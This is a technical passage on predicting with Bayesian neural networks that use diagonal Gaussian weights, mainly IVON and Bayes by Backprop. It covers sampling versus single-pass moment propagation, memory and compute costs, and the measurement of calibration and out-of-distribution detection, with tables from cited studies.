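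## Making predictions, and the cost in memory and time

Training a diagonal Gaussian with IVON takes little more computation than training an ordinary network. Most of the extra computation comes after training, because averaging over the weights usually means running the network many times for each prediction.

### Averaging over draws

The standard approach is Monte Carlo, which estimates an average by random sampling. To classify an input x with S draws:

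1. Draw a value for every weight from its Gaussian, w = μ + σε.
2. Run the network on x with these weights and apply the softmax to get class probabilities.
3. Repeat both steps until there are S sets of probabilities.
4. Average the S probabilities for each class.

In regression, the average of the S outputs estimates the mean. Their variance, plus the variance of the noise, estimates the total variance.

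The average has to be over the probabilities, not the logits, which are the raw outputs that go into the softmax. Suppose one draw gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.4. The predictive probability is their average, 0.70. Averaging the differences between the two classes' logits, 6.91 and −0.41, gives 3.25, which converts back to a probability of 0.963. Averaging the logits lets one very confident draw dominate the result.

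For S draws, the standard error of the Monte Carlo estimate is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √S, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. If the draws vary as much as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 do, their standard deviation is 0.245, and the standard error is 0.077 with 10 draws, 0.024 with 100 and 0.008 with 1,000.

The NLL converges faster than that. With S draws, the random error adds about v/(2p²S) nats on average, where p is the exact predictive probability of the true answer and v is the variance of the probability from a single draw. With p = 0.6 and v = 0.06, this is 0.010 nats for 8 draws and 0.0017 for 50.

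The approximation fails when only a few draws of the weights give the true answer a high probability. If 2% of draws give it a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.001, the exact average is 0.019. A set of 50 draws has a 36% chance of containing none of that 2%, and the estimate is then 0.001. Networks with wide Gaussians therefore tend to need more draws.

### Using only the means

A simple shortcut is to set every weight to its mean and run the network once, as Graves did in 2011. The program can then discard the variances.

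Predicting with the mean weights does not give the average prediction, because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights. If the sum entering a ReLU unit is distributed as N(0, 0.1²), the mean weights give an output of 0, but the average output is 0.04. Wei and Khardon (2023), in *Variational Inference on the Final-Layer Output of Neural Networks*, proved that for some networks and diagonal Gaussians, no single setting of the weights reproduces the average output for every input.

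Using the means also removes all the epistemic uncertainty, since there is only one prediction and nothing for it to disagree with. The loss shows up in the predicted probabilities much more than in accuracy. Shen and colleagues compared the means with an average over 64 draws, for image classifiers trained with IVON:

| Data and network | Accuracy, means | Accuracy, 64 draws | NLL, means | NLL, 64 draws | ECE, means | ECE, 64 draws |
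| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 26 million weights | 77.3% | 77.5% | 0.884 | 0.869 | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, 11 million weights | 74.5% | 75.1% | 1.284 | 0.912 | 15.2 points | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 272,000 weights | 92.5% | 92.7% | 0.256 | 0.219 | 3.4 points | 0.8 points |

On CIFAR-100, the same network trained with SGD had an NLL of 1.083 and an ECE of 11.3 points, both better than the scores from predicting with IVON's means. Training with IVON and then predicting with the means can therefore give worse probabilities than ordinary training, but this depends on the task. In Chen's audio experiment, the means alone gave most of the improvement in calibration.

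### How many draws are enough

On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues' 20-layer classifier improved as they added draws, especially in NLL, until the gains levelled off. For GPT-2, averaging improved validation perplexity only with more than eight draws.

The 1/S term would produce a threshold like this. The average over a few draws contains random error that the means do not have, so it is better only once that error is smaller than the benefit of averaging. This probably also explains why four draws or fewer could give lower accuracy than the means in Chen's experiment.

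Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, varied the number of draws for three kinds of network. Performance on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 50 draws for a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model. Small regression networks needed about 1,000 draws. A small classifier of clothing images was still improving between 1,000 and 5,000 draws, but its NLL fell by only 0.02. The transformer may have needed the fewest draws because it had Gaussians on only a few of its layers, which limits how much its draws can vary.

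For a large classifier, 50 draws is a reasonable starting point, and a plot of validation NLL against the number of draws, S, will show whether fewer would do. For exploration, the randomness from using few draws is useful. In the mushroom experiment, Blundell and colleagues averaged only two draws before each choice and noted that using more would reduce exploration.

### Pushing means and variances through the layers

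A program can also avoid sampling by computing a mean and a variance for every unit, layer by layer, in one pass. Suppose that input i to a unit has mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ², and its weight has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². If all of these are independent, the unit's sum has

mean Σᵢ μᵢmᵢ + μ_b

variance Σᵢ (mᵢ²σᵢ² + μᵢ²sᵢ² + sᵢ²σᵢ²) + σ_b²

where μ_b and σ_b² belong to the bias. In the first layer the inputs are known numbers, so sᵢ is zero and only the first term in the brackets remains. Local reparameterisation uses the same formula, and the example given for it, with inputs of 1 and 2, had a variance of 0.37. If each of those inputs also had a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance would rise to 0.47.

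The variance formula is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated. For a given x, the units in the first hidden layer are uncorrelated because each has its own independent weights. Units in the next layer all receive the same random inputs, so their sums are correlated even though their weights are not. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme example. If 100 units all copy one input distributed as N(0, 1), their average is also N(0, 1), but a calculation that treats the units as independent gives it a variance of 0.01.

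The next step is the ReLU. For a sum that is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the exact mean of the output is the formula that probabilistic backpropagation uses, mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s). The average of the squared output is

(m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s)

and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance. Using these exact values is called moment matching. Li and colleagues instead replace the ReLU by its tangent at m. A positive m then passes through with its standard deviation unchanged, and a negative m gives an output of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

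| Sum entering the ReLU | Exact output mean | Exact output standard deviation | Tangent: mean | Tangent: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N(3, 1) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| N(0.5, 1) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 1 |
| N(−0.5, 1) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

The two agree when the sum is far above zero and differ when it could plausibly fall on either side of zero, where the ReLU bends. The tangent passes through the ReLU's value at m, so the means in Li and colleagues' method are exactly those of the network run at its mean weights. In regression, their method therefore predicts the same value as the mean weights alone and adds an error bar.

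*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) uses moment matching in training as well as prediction. With enough hidden units, the sums are close to Gaussian, so the program can compute the expected log-likelihood from their means and covariances, and the gradients contain no noise from drawing weights. The drawbacks are the computation needed for the covariances, the approximation in their formulas and, as Li and colleagues point out, the need to derive new formulas by hand for each activation function.

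Kuang and Lin removed that approximation by deriving exact means and covariances for layers with five activation functions, including the ReLU and its smooth relative, the GeLU. Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output and so need the covariance between the two. The mean and covariance are exact for a Gaussian input, but the method then replaces each layer's output with a Gaussian before passing it to the next layer.

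Kuang and Lin show how replacing the distribution of a hidden unit's output with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance can fail. Suppose the unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only when it receives more than 3. The next unit never switches on, but the matching Gaussian, N(1, 1), gives it about a 2.3% chance of doing so.

### How accurate a single pass is

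Li and colleagues compared their single-pass method with sampling on 11 small regression datasets, using diagonal Gaussians fitted with IVON. The single pass was better than 1,000 draws, or statistically tied with them, on all 11. They also tested it on five image datasets, with Gaussians in the attention layers of a vision transformer's last two blocks. On all five, the single pass had a lower NLL than 50 draws, and the two methods' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other. On CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.451 for the single pass and 0.568 for sampling.

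The comparison somewhat favours the single pass because Li and colleagues tuned a scaling factor for its predictive variance on validation data and describe no such adjustment for sampling. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning, which a user could also apply to sampled predictions.

The results for GPT-2 were also much weaker. In the paper's table, the single pass has a higher NLL than sampling on two of the three language tasks, although the paper describes it as systematically outperforming sampling there. On one of these tasks, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy was 41.6% with the single pass and 66.5% with sampling. The GPT-2 experiments used a diagonal Laplace approximation. The method fixes part of each attention layer at its mean, because the softmax inside attention does not give an approximately Gaussian output.

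Li and colleagues also replaced the tangent with moment matching, again on diagonal Laplace Gaussians, which made the predictions worse. On handwritten digits, the NLL was 0.867 with moment matching and 0.095 with the tangent. This is surprising, since moment matching is more accurate for each unit. The Gaussians were probably poor. Sampling from a Laplace approximation often gives bad predictions, and a more accurate calculation should reproduce those bad predictions, whereas the tangent stays close to the trained network. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence that a method computes the Gaussian's predictions correctly.

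Kuang and Lin measured that directly by comparing each method's output distribution with the result of a very large number of samples. They ran 36 random networks with fixed weights at three levels of input noise. With large noise, the KL divergence from the sampled result was typically about 340 times higher for the tangent method than for exact moment matching. For two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network at a few chosen inputs, it was typically 33 times higher and 2,000 times higher. With small noise, moment matching was still more accurate than the tangent method in all 32 cases where the tangent method gave a finite result.

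This has a theoretical explanation when the activation function is smooth. Reducing the input variance tenfold then reduces the error of moment matching about a hundredfold, but generally reduces the error of the tangent method only tenfold.

Kuang and Lin also tested networks with one hidden layer and a variationally fitted Gaussian over the weights. The KL divergence was about ten times lower than for a leading earlier method based on a truncated power series, but it was not zero, because the product of a random weight and a random input is not Gaussian. Exact moment matching does not yet cover the softmax or attention, and they did not try it on large networks. It is the more accurate choice for a small regression network, while the tangent method is more practical for a large transformer, where its predictions are worth checking against samples on validation data.

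### Memory

A network with 25.6 million weights, the size of a standard 50-layer image classifier, takes 102 MB at 32 bits per weight. A diagonal Gaussian stores two numbers per weight, and an ensemble stores every member in full:

| Method | Storage | Forward passes per prediction | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point network | 102 MB | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, means only | 102 MB | 1 | 1 |
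| Diagonal Gaussian, S draws | 205 MB | S | 1 |
| Ensemble of five point networks | 512 MB | 5 | 5 |
| Five diagonal Gaussians, S draws from each | 1,024 MB | 5S | 5 |

Drawing weights as they are needed keeps storage at 205 MB for any S. Drawing S sets of weights once and keeping them would make predictions repeatable, but 50 sets would take 5.1 GB. Saving the random number generator's seed gives the same repeatability with almost no extra storage.

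Pruning can reduce storage below that of the unpruned point network. Blundell and colleagues removed 95% of the weights in their digit network, leaving 120,000. Storing a mean and a standard deviation for each takes 240,000 numbers, a tenth of the 2.4 million in the unpruned point network, although the program must also record the positions of the remaining weights.

Some methods reduce the storage of ensembles instead. BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. For a layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs, five members need 1.45 million numbers instead of 7.2 million. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that the members were nearly identical. Their disagreement on CIFAR-10, measured as mutual information, was 0.002, compared with 0.037 for a full ensemble, so BatchEnsemble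 lost most of the epistemic uncertainty. Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and shorter training than BatchEnsemble's inventors, who had reported better results.

### Training time

In Blundell and colleagues' digit experiment, each step of Bayes by Backprop took about twice as long as a step with dropout, and the two methods converged at similar rates. The time per step rises with the number of draws, because every draw needs its own forward and backward pass. When Wei and Khardon trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, an epoch of variational training of the weights took 4.3 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training.

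Wei and Khardon's own method took only 1.1 times as long. Its network predicts a mean and a variance for each final output instead of using a distribution over weights, so sampling means drawing ten numbers for ten classes and needs only one pass through the network. The model is less expressive, however, and on shifted data a single network of this kind was less well calibrated than one with Gaussian weights.

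Shen and colleagues measured the time and the peak GPU memory of complete training runs:

| Network | AdamW | IVON | VOGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20-layer image classifier, 272,000 weights | 0.38 hours, 1.7 GB | 0.38 hours, 1.7 GB | 0.68 hours, 2.0 GB |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 15.0 hours, 21.8 GB | 18.5 hours, 23.2 GB | |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 hours, 23.7 GB | 44.7 hours, 27.7 GB | |

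VOGN took 1.8 times as long as AdamW because it needs a separate gradient for every example. IVON was as fast as AdamW on the small classifier but took 23% and 19% longer on the two language models. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because IVON has to sample weights and their code was not fully optimised. IVON also needed extra memory on both language models, about 2.8 numbers per weight, even though it stores the same number of values between steps as AdamW. Temporary copies of the means and the noise may account for the difference.

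Drawing several sets of weights per training step improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10. Training on several GPUs gives some of this benefit without extra computation, because each GPU can draw its own weights for its share of the minibatch.

### Prediction time

Li and colleagues timed predictions for one image at a time on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The times are in milliseconds, and sampling used 50 draws for the transformer:

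| Method | Vision transformer | Small digit network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass of the point network | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| Sampling from a diagonal Gaussian | 208 | 190 |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| Single pass with means and variances, keeping correlations in attention | 14.7 | |
| Single pass with means and variances only | 4.4 | 0.54 |

For the transformer, sampling took 56 times as long as the point network, nearly all because it ran fifty passes. Drawing the weights added only about 11% to each pass. A GPU can run many draws in parallel, which saves time but not computation. The single pass took 16% longer than the point network. Keeping the correlations in the attention layers more than tripled the time and left the NLL, accuracy and calibration almost unchanged, though the correlations may matter more when more than two blocks have Gaussian weights.

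If only the last layer has Gaussian weights, sampling should take almost no extra time, because the program can run the other layers once and reuse their output. But in Li and colleagues' test, sampling from a last-layer Laplace approximation took 189 milliseconds, about as long as 50 full passes, so the software was evidently rerunning the whole network for every draw. Anyone using such a method should check whether their software does this.

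Whether a diagonal Gaussian needs less total computation than an ensemble depends on the number of predictions. Suppose training takes 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and training on one image takes as much computation as three forward passes. One run is then equivalent to 384 million passes, and an ensemble of five needs four more runs than the Gaussian, or about 1.5 billion passes. With 50 draws, the Gaussian uses 45 more passes per prediction than the ensemble, so its total computation exceeds the ensemble's after about 34 million predictions. With eight draws, that happens after about 510 million.

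## Measuring calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Whether fifty forward passes per prediction are worth the computation depends on how good the resulting uncertainty estimates are. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs call for different tests, and a network can pass one and fail the other. On familiar data, the main test is calibration, which compares the predicted probabilities with how often the predictions are correct. For unfamiliar inputs, the usual test is whether the network is more uncertain about them than about familiar ones.

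### Calibration in classification

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely class. The classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. For two classes, *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) writes this as P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every p, where h(X) is the predicted probability of class 1.

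Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so programs sort them into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9. The expected calibration error compares the accuracy of each bin B with its average confidence and weights the gap by the bin's share of the N predictions:

ECE = Σ_B (|B|/N) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Suppose a two-class network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The maximum calibration error, which Valdenegro-Toro suggests for risk-averse applications, is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

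A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point (0.6, 0.6) is on the diagonal and the point (0.9, 0.8) is below it, which indicates overconfidence.

Two other scores need no bins. With pₙ(c) for the predictive probability of class c on example n, and yₙ for the right class, they are

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(yₙ)

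Brier = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c (pₙ(c) − tₙ(c))²

where tₙ(c) is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. (For two classes, some software counts only one of them, which halves the Brier score.) Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. The NLL punishes confident mistakes much harder. A prediction that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9 nats, while the Brier score can never exceed 2.

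Here are the 200 predictions again, with the same 140 right answers but different confidences:

| Confidence in the two groups | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.609 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 70% | 0 | 0.587 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.42 |

Lowering the first group's confidence to 0.8 improves every score except accuracy. The last row is also perfectly calibrated, but it no longer separates the easier cases from the harder ones. Its NLL and Brier score are worse than those of the overconfident network in the first row.

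### Calibration in regression

A regression network predicts a distribution over numbers, which gives an interval for each input. *Coverage* is the share of test points whose true value falls inside the interval, so 90% intervals should have about 90% coverage. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) extends this requirement to intervals of every level.

For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and variance v, the 90% interval is m ± 1.645√v. In the earlier straight-line example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, this is m ± 0.90 at x = 1 and m ± 1.85 at x = 5. An interval that accounts only for the noise, and not for uncertainty about the line, is m ± 0.82 at both points. If the true line were a random draw from the Gaussian, this narrower interval would contain the measurement 87% of the time at x = 1 but only 54% of the time at x = 5.

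Good coverage is not enough, because a forecast can have it while ignoring the input altogether, by always giving the overall distribution of the answers. Useful intervals must also be narrow, a property called sharpness. Average coverage can also hide local failures, such as 99% coverage where training data are dense and 81% where they are sparse. The Gaussian NLL,

½ ln(2πv) + (y − m)²/(2v)

rewards both properties, since the first term grows when the interval is too wide and the second when it is too narrow.

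### How a low ECE can mislead

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 are right, and 70 of 100 at confidence 0.6. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for all 200 predictions, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but cannot add any.

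With limited data, narrow bins cause the opposite error and can make a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with confidence 0.8, their accuracy differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, purely by chance. With a thousand predictions, the average gap is about 0.01.

The effect of the number of bins on the ECE varies in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences clustered at a few values such as 95 and 100. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), where the task is to classify every pixel of an image, going from 20 to 50 bins changed the ECE of most methods only slightly and left their ranking stable. Recomputing the ECE with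 a few bin counts takes seconds, so it is worth doing.

A model that ignores its input can also have an ECE of zero. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always predicts 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time. ECE reported without accuracy is therefore little evidence of how good a model's predictions are.

For a network with distributions over its weights, the ECE also ignores how much the sampled predictions disagree. Suppose the average prediction is 0.6 on each of 200 inputs. The draws agree on half of the inputs, where 70 predictions are right, and conflict on the other half, where 50 are right. The ECE is 0 because 120 of the 200 predictions are right. This network fails Hoarau's stricter criterion, *epistemic calibration*, which requires the average prediction to match the true frequency separately for each pattern of sampled predictions.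 When a network meets the criterion, the variance of its draws equals their average squared distance from the true frequency. Hoarau found substantial differences on this measure between methods with similar predictive performance.

### Temperature scaling, the cheap rival

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a single number T before the softmax. One picks the T that minimises the NLL on held-out data, and a T above 1 lowers the network's confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

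For the 200 predictions in the first example, the best T is 1.54. It lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.81 in the first group and from 0.6 to 0.57 in the second. The NLL falls from 0.609 to 0.588, almost as low as when only the first group changed. The ECE falls only to 0.02, because a single T cannot correct the first group without worsening the calibration of the second.

Any comparison involving a diagonal Gaussian should include temperature scaling. The Gaussian may have a lower ECE than an unscaled point network only because its average confidence is lower, and temperature scaling can achieve that with one forward pass per prediction. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends comparing likelihoods only after giving every method its own best temperature, including ensembles, whose likelihood is also rarely best at T = 1.

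Networks with sampled weights can need a large calibration correction. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) sampled weights with a relative of SGLD, and fitting one temperature cut the ECE from 0.193 to 0.079.

With several draws, one can apply temperature scaling to each draw's logits before averaging or to the averaged prediction. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found nearly the same best temperature either way, but scaling before averaging can change the predicted class for a few inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that scaling each ensemble member mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty, and adds a second constant to adjust epistemic uncertainty.

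The equivalent for regression multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one constant c. For Gaussian predictions, the best c² is the average of (y − m)²/v on held-out data. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), a study of predicted energies and forces between atoms, found constants close to 1 for models trained directly on the NLL.

A diagonal Gaussian can still improve calibration over ordinary training after temperature scaling. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) applied temperature scaling to every method on two graph datasets with two network designs each. Bayes by Backprop had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all four cases, by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. But its ECE was between 8 and 15 points, with a standard deviation over five runs as high as 3 points, so this is modest evidence.

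Fitting a temperature to familiar data does not help a network recognise unfamiliar data. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network with calibrated confidence can still be confidently wrong when the data change.

### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection is a ranking task. The network gives every input an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of its prediction or the mutual information, and a detector flags the inputs whose score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores are:

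| Images | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.04, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 |

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting one half. Here the unfamiliar image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged at each threshold.

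The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only five unfamiliar images, the detector has to catch them all, which lowers the threshold to 0.04. It then also flags the familiar images at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, a rate of 60%. Despite its AUROC of 0.80, this detector would send three out of five familiar images for review. Raising the lowest unfamiliar score from 0.04 to 0.12 would increase the AUROC only to 0.88 but cut the false-positive rate to 20%.

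Both measures depend on the choice of unfamiliar data. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, criticise the common practice of training on CIFAR-10 and testing against only one other dataset. They call for several, including "near" sets that resemble the training images and "far" sets that do not.

### Do the tests agree?

Researchers usually judge epistemic uncertainty by OOD detection and active learning, although neither measures it directly. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a more direct test based on *regret*, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect model would avoid. If an image is truly a cat with probability 0.9 and the network gives 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under the log loss (the NLL of one prediction) and 0.245 under the Brier score. If only the predicted class counts, the regret is zero, since the network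 still chooses "cat". For an exact Bayesian posterior, the mutual information is the expected log-loss regret.

Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, which ordinary datasets with one label per image do not contain. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the spread of their answers as the true probabilities. The main one, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used DCIC, a group of eight smaller image collections, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with guesses of each person's age.

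One study compared fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a diagonal Gaussian fitted as in Bayes by Backprop. In its regret test, each method accepts images in order from least to most uncertain, and its score is the average regret of the accepted images over all possible cut-offs. The study rescaled the scores so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one.

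The rankings differed depending on the measure. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between regret and out-of-distribution detection was 0.18 for near sets and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between regret and active learning was also 0.18. Chance does not explain the low correlations, because the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93.

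The diagonal Gaussian is a clear example of the disagreement. The table gives its rank on each task:

| Task | CIFAR-10H, 14 methods | DCIC, 15 methods | APPA-REAL, 14 methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying avoidable error | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Detecting near OOD images | 9th | | 2nd |
| Detecting far OOD images | 13th | 15th | 9th |
| Active learning | 14th | 9th to 14th | 12th |
| Accuracy of its predictions | 14th | 10th to 15th | 12th |

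The regret ranks use the log loss, except on APPA-REAL, where they use the absolute error in years. On CIFAR-10H, the diagonal Gaussian ranked 3rd under the Brier score and 5th when only the predicted class counted. On DCIC, its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.500, no better than guessing. DDU, a method that scores images by how unusual their internal features are, had the best average AUROC on DCIC but ranked 14th on regret.

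The diagonal Gaussian ranked high on regret but was less accurate than the deep ensemble, at 89.1% against 95.9% on CIFAR-10H. The rescaling does not account for this difference, because it compares each method only with the best ordering of its own mistakes. Without the rescaling, the diagonal Gaussian came 6th. Its epistemic score was also no better at finding avoidable error than its total uncertainty (0.375 against 0.360 under the log loss, where lower is better), so separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not help here.

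Its last place in active learning is harder to interpret, because each method retrained its own network. Its average accuracy over nine rounds of labelling was 0.623, compared with 0.776 for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images, but this gap may reflect a less accurate network more than a poor choice of images. On the face data, Paplhám and colleagues also retrained the diagonal Gaussian network on randomly chosen images. Its average error was 6.81 years with those images and 6.48 years with images chosen using its uncertainty.

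The tests disagree because each has a different ideal score. The best OOD score is the ratio of an input's density in the unfamiliar data to its density in the familiar data, which does not depend on the labels. The best active-learning score is how much a new label would improve the retrained model across all inputs, and correcting a large error on a rare kind of image may improve it little. On DCIC, even choosing images to label by their true regret performed close to or below random choice.

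In this study, fifty people's answers only approximate the true probabilities, and the regret includes errors from a badly suited or badly trained network as well as from too little data. Paplhám and colleagues used one network design per dataset and did not test IVON, which might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

### Testing one's own network

A sound test of a diagonal Gaussian network includes the following:

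- A validation set for choosing the temperature, the number of draws and any threshold, and a separate test set for the final scores.
- A point network with temperature scaling, as well as a small deep ensemble if the budget allows. The Gaussian network should get its own temperature too.
- Accuracy, NLL and Brier score together, with the ECE at two or three bin counts and a reliability diagram. In regression, the equivalents are the average error, the NLL, and coverage at several levels along with the width of the intervals.
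- At least three training runs, because small differences in ECE often disappear between runs. Test-set size matters as well. With 100 test points, the measured coverage of a perfect 90% interval has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.
- Both near and far OOD sets, with the AUROC and the false-positive rate for each.
- A trial of the actual decision that the uncertainty will inform. If people will review the most uncertain cases, the right measure is the error rate on the cases they do not review. If the uncertainty will choose which examples to label, only retraining on those labels, against a random choice for the same network, can show whether it helps.

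Lafage and colleagues' library, Torch-Uncertainty, computes most of these scores and draws reliability diagrams. It also provides six out-of-distribution image collections and twelve sets of corrupted or otherwise altered images.

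## Calibration on data like the training data

Researchers usually test calibration on examples from the same dataset as the training data. On such data, a diagonal Gaussian fitted with IVON is usually better calibrated than a point network, while one fitted with Bayes by Backprop often is not. Almost none of these studies applied temperature scaling to the point network, which could have narrowed the gap.

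### Image classifiers

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, as a test of their own optimiser. On ImageNet they trained a 50-layer network with 26 million weights for 200 epochs with each optimiser:

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 6.6 points |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 3.8 points |
| IVON, means only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 3.5 points |
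| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 2.2 points |

Most of the accuracy gain over SGD came from the learned means, and most of the calibration gain came from averaging over draws. SGD's ECE varied by 0.9 points between runs, so the difference between 3.8 and 3.5 could easily be due to chance.

They also trained four networks, with 272,000 to 11 million weights, on each of three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes). They tuned every optimiser on only one of the twelve combinations and mostly reused the settings for the rest. The average ECE over all twelve was 9.0 points for SGD, 7.6 for IVON's means and 2.4 for IVON with 64 draws. Averaging over draws accounted for nearly four fifths of the improvement over SGD. The means alone had a higher ECE than SGD in four of the twelve.

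Averaging made calibration worse only for the smallest network on TinyImageNet. SGD and IVON's mean weights both had an ECE of 2.0 points there, and averaging predictions over 64 draws raised it to 6.0. All three were about 51% accurate. A network that small probably can't fit the training images closely enough to become overconfident. If so, averaging made a well-calibrated network underconfident.

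For the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues compared more methods, running each five times. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off at random during prediction and averages the results.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0 points |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 5.3 points |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3 points |
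| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.8 points |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 2.4 points |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.8 points |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8 points |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4 points |
| Mixture of five IVON Gaussians | 94.4% | 0.179 | 2.9 points |

Dropout, which uses no Gaussians, matched IVON's ECE but had worse NLL. The ensemble beat every individual network on accuracy and NLL but needed five times as much training. The mixture of five IVON Gaussians had the best accuracy and NLL, but its ECE was higher than that of a single IVON Gaussian. Averaging the predictions of five well-calibrated networks tends to raise accuracy and lower confidence, so the mixture was probably underconfident. A single temperature fitted on held-out data would correct much of that.

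### Same Gaussians, different fit

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit a diagonal Gaussian. In the CIFAR-10 comparison they also started from the same variances, used the KL term at full strength and averaged over the same number of draws. Bayes by Backprop had an ECE of 5.3 points and IVON had 0.8, so the diagonal shape cannot explain Bayes by Backprop's poor result.

The optimiser may partly explain why Bayes by Backprop compared unfavourably with SGD. AdamW did badly on this network, with 90.0% accuracy, an NLL of 0.589 and an ECE of 7.4 points. Bayes by Backprop used the same learning rate as AdamW and beat it on every measure. If it ran on Adam, as the shared learning rate suggests, then the Gaussians improved on the matching point network, and the comparison with SGD reflects the difference in optimiser as well as the use of Gaussians.

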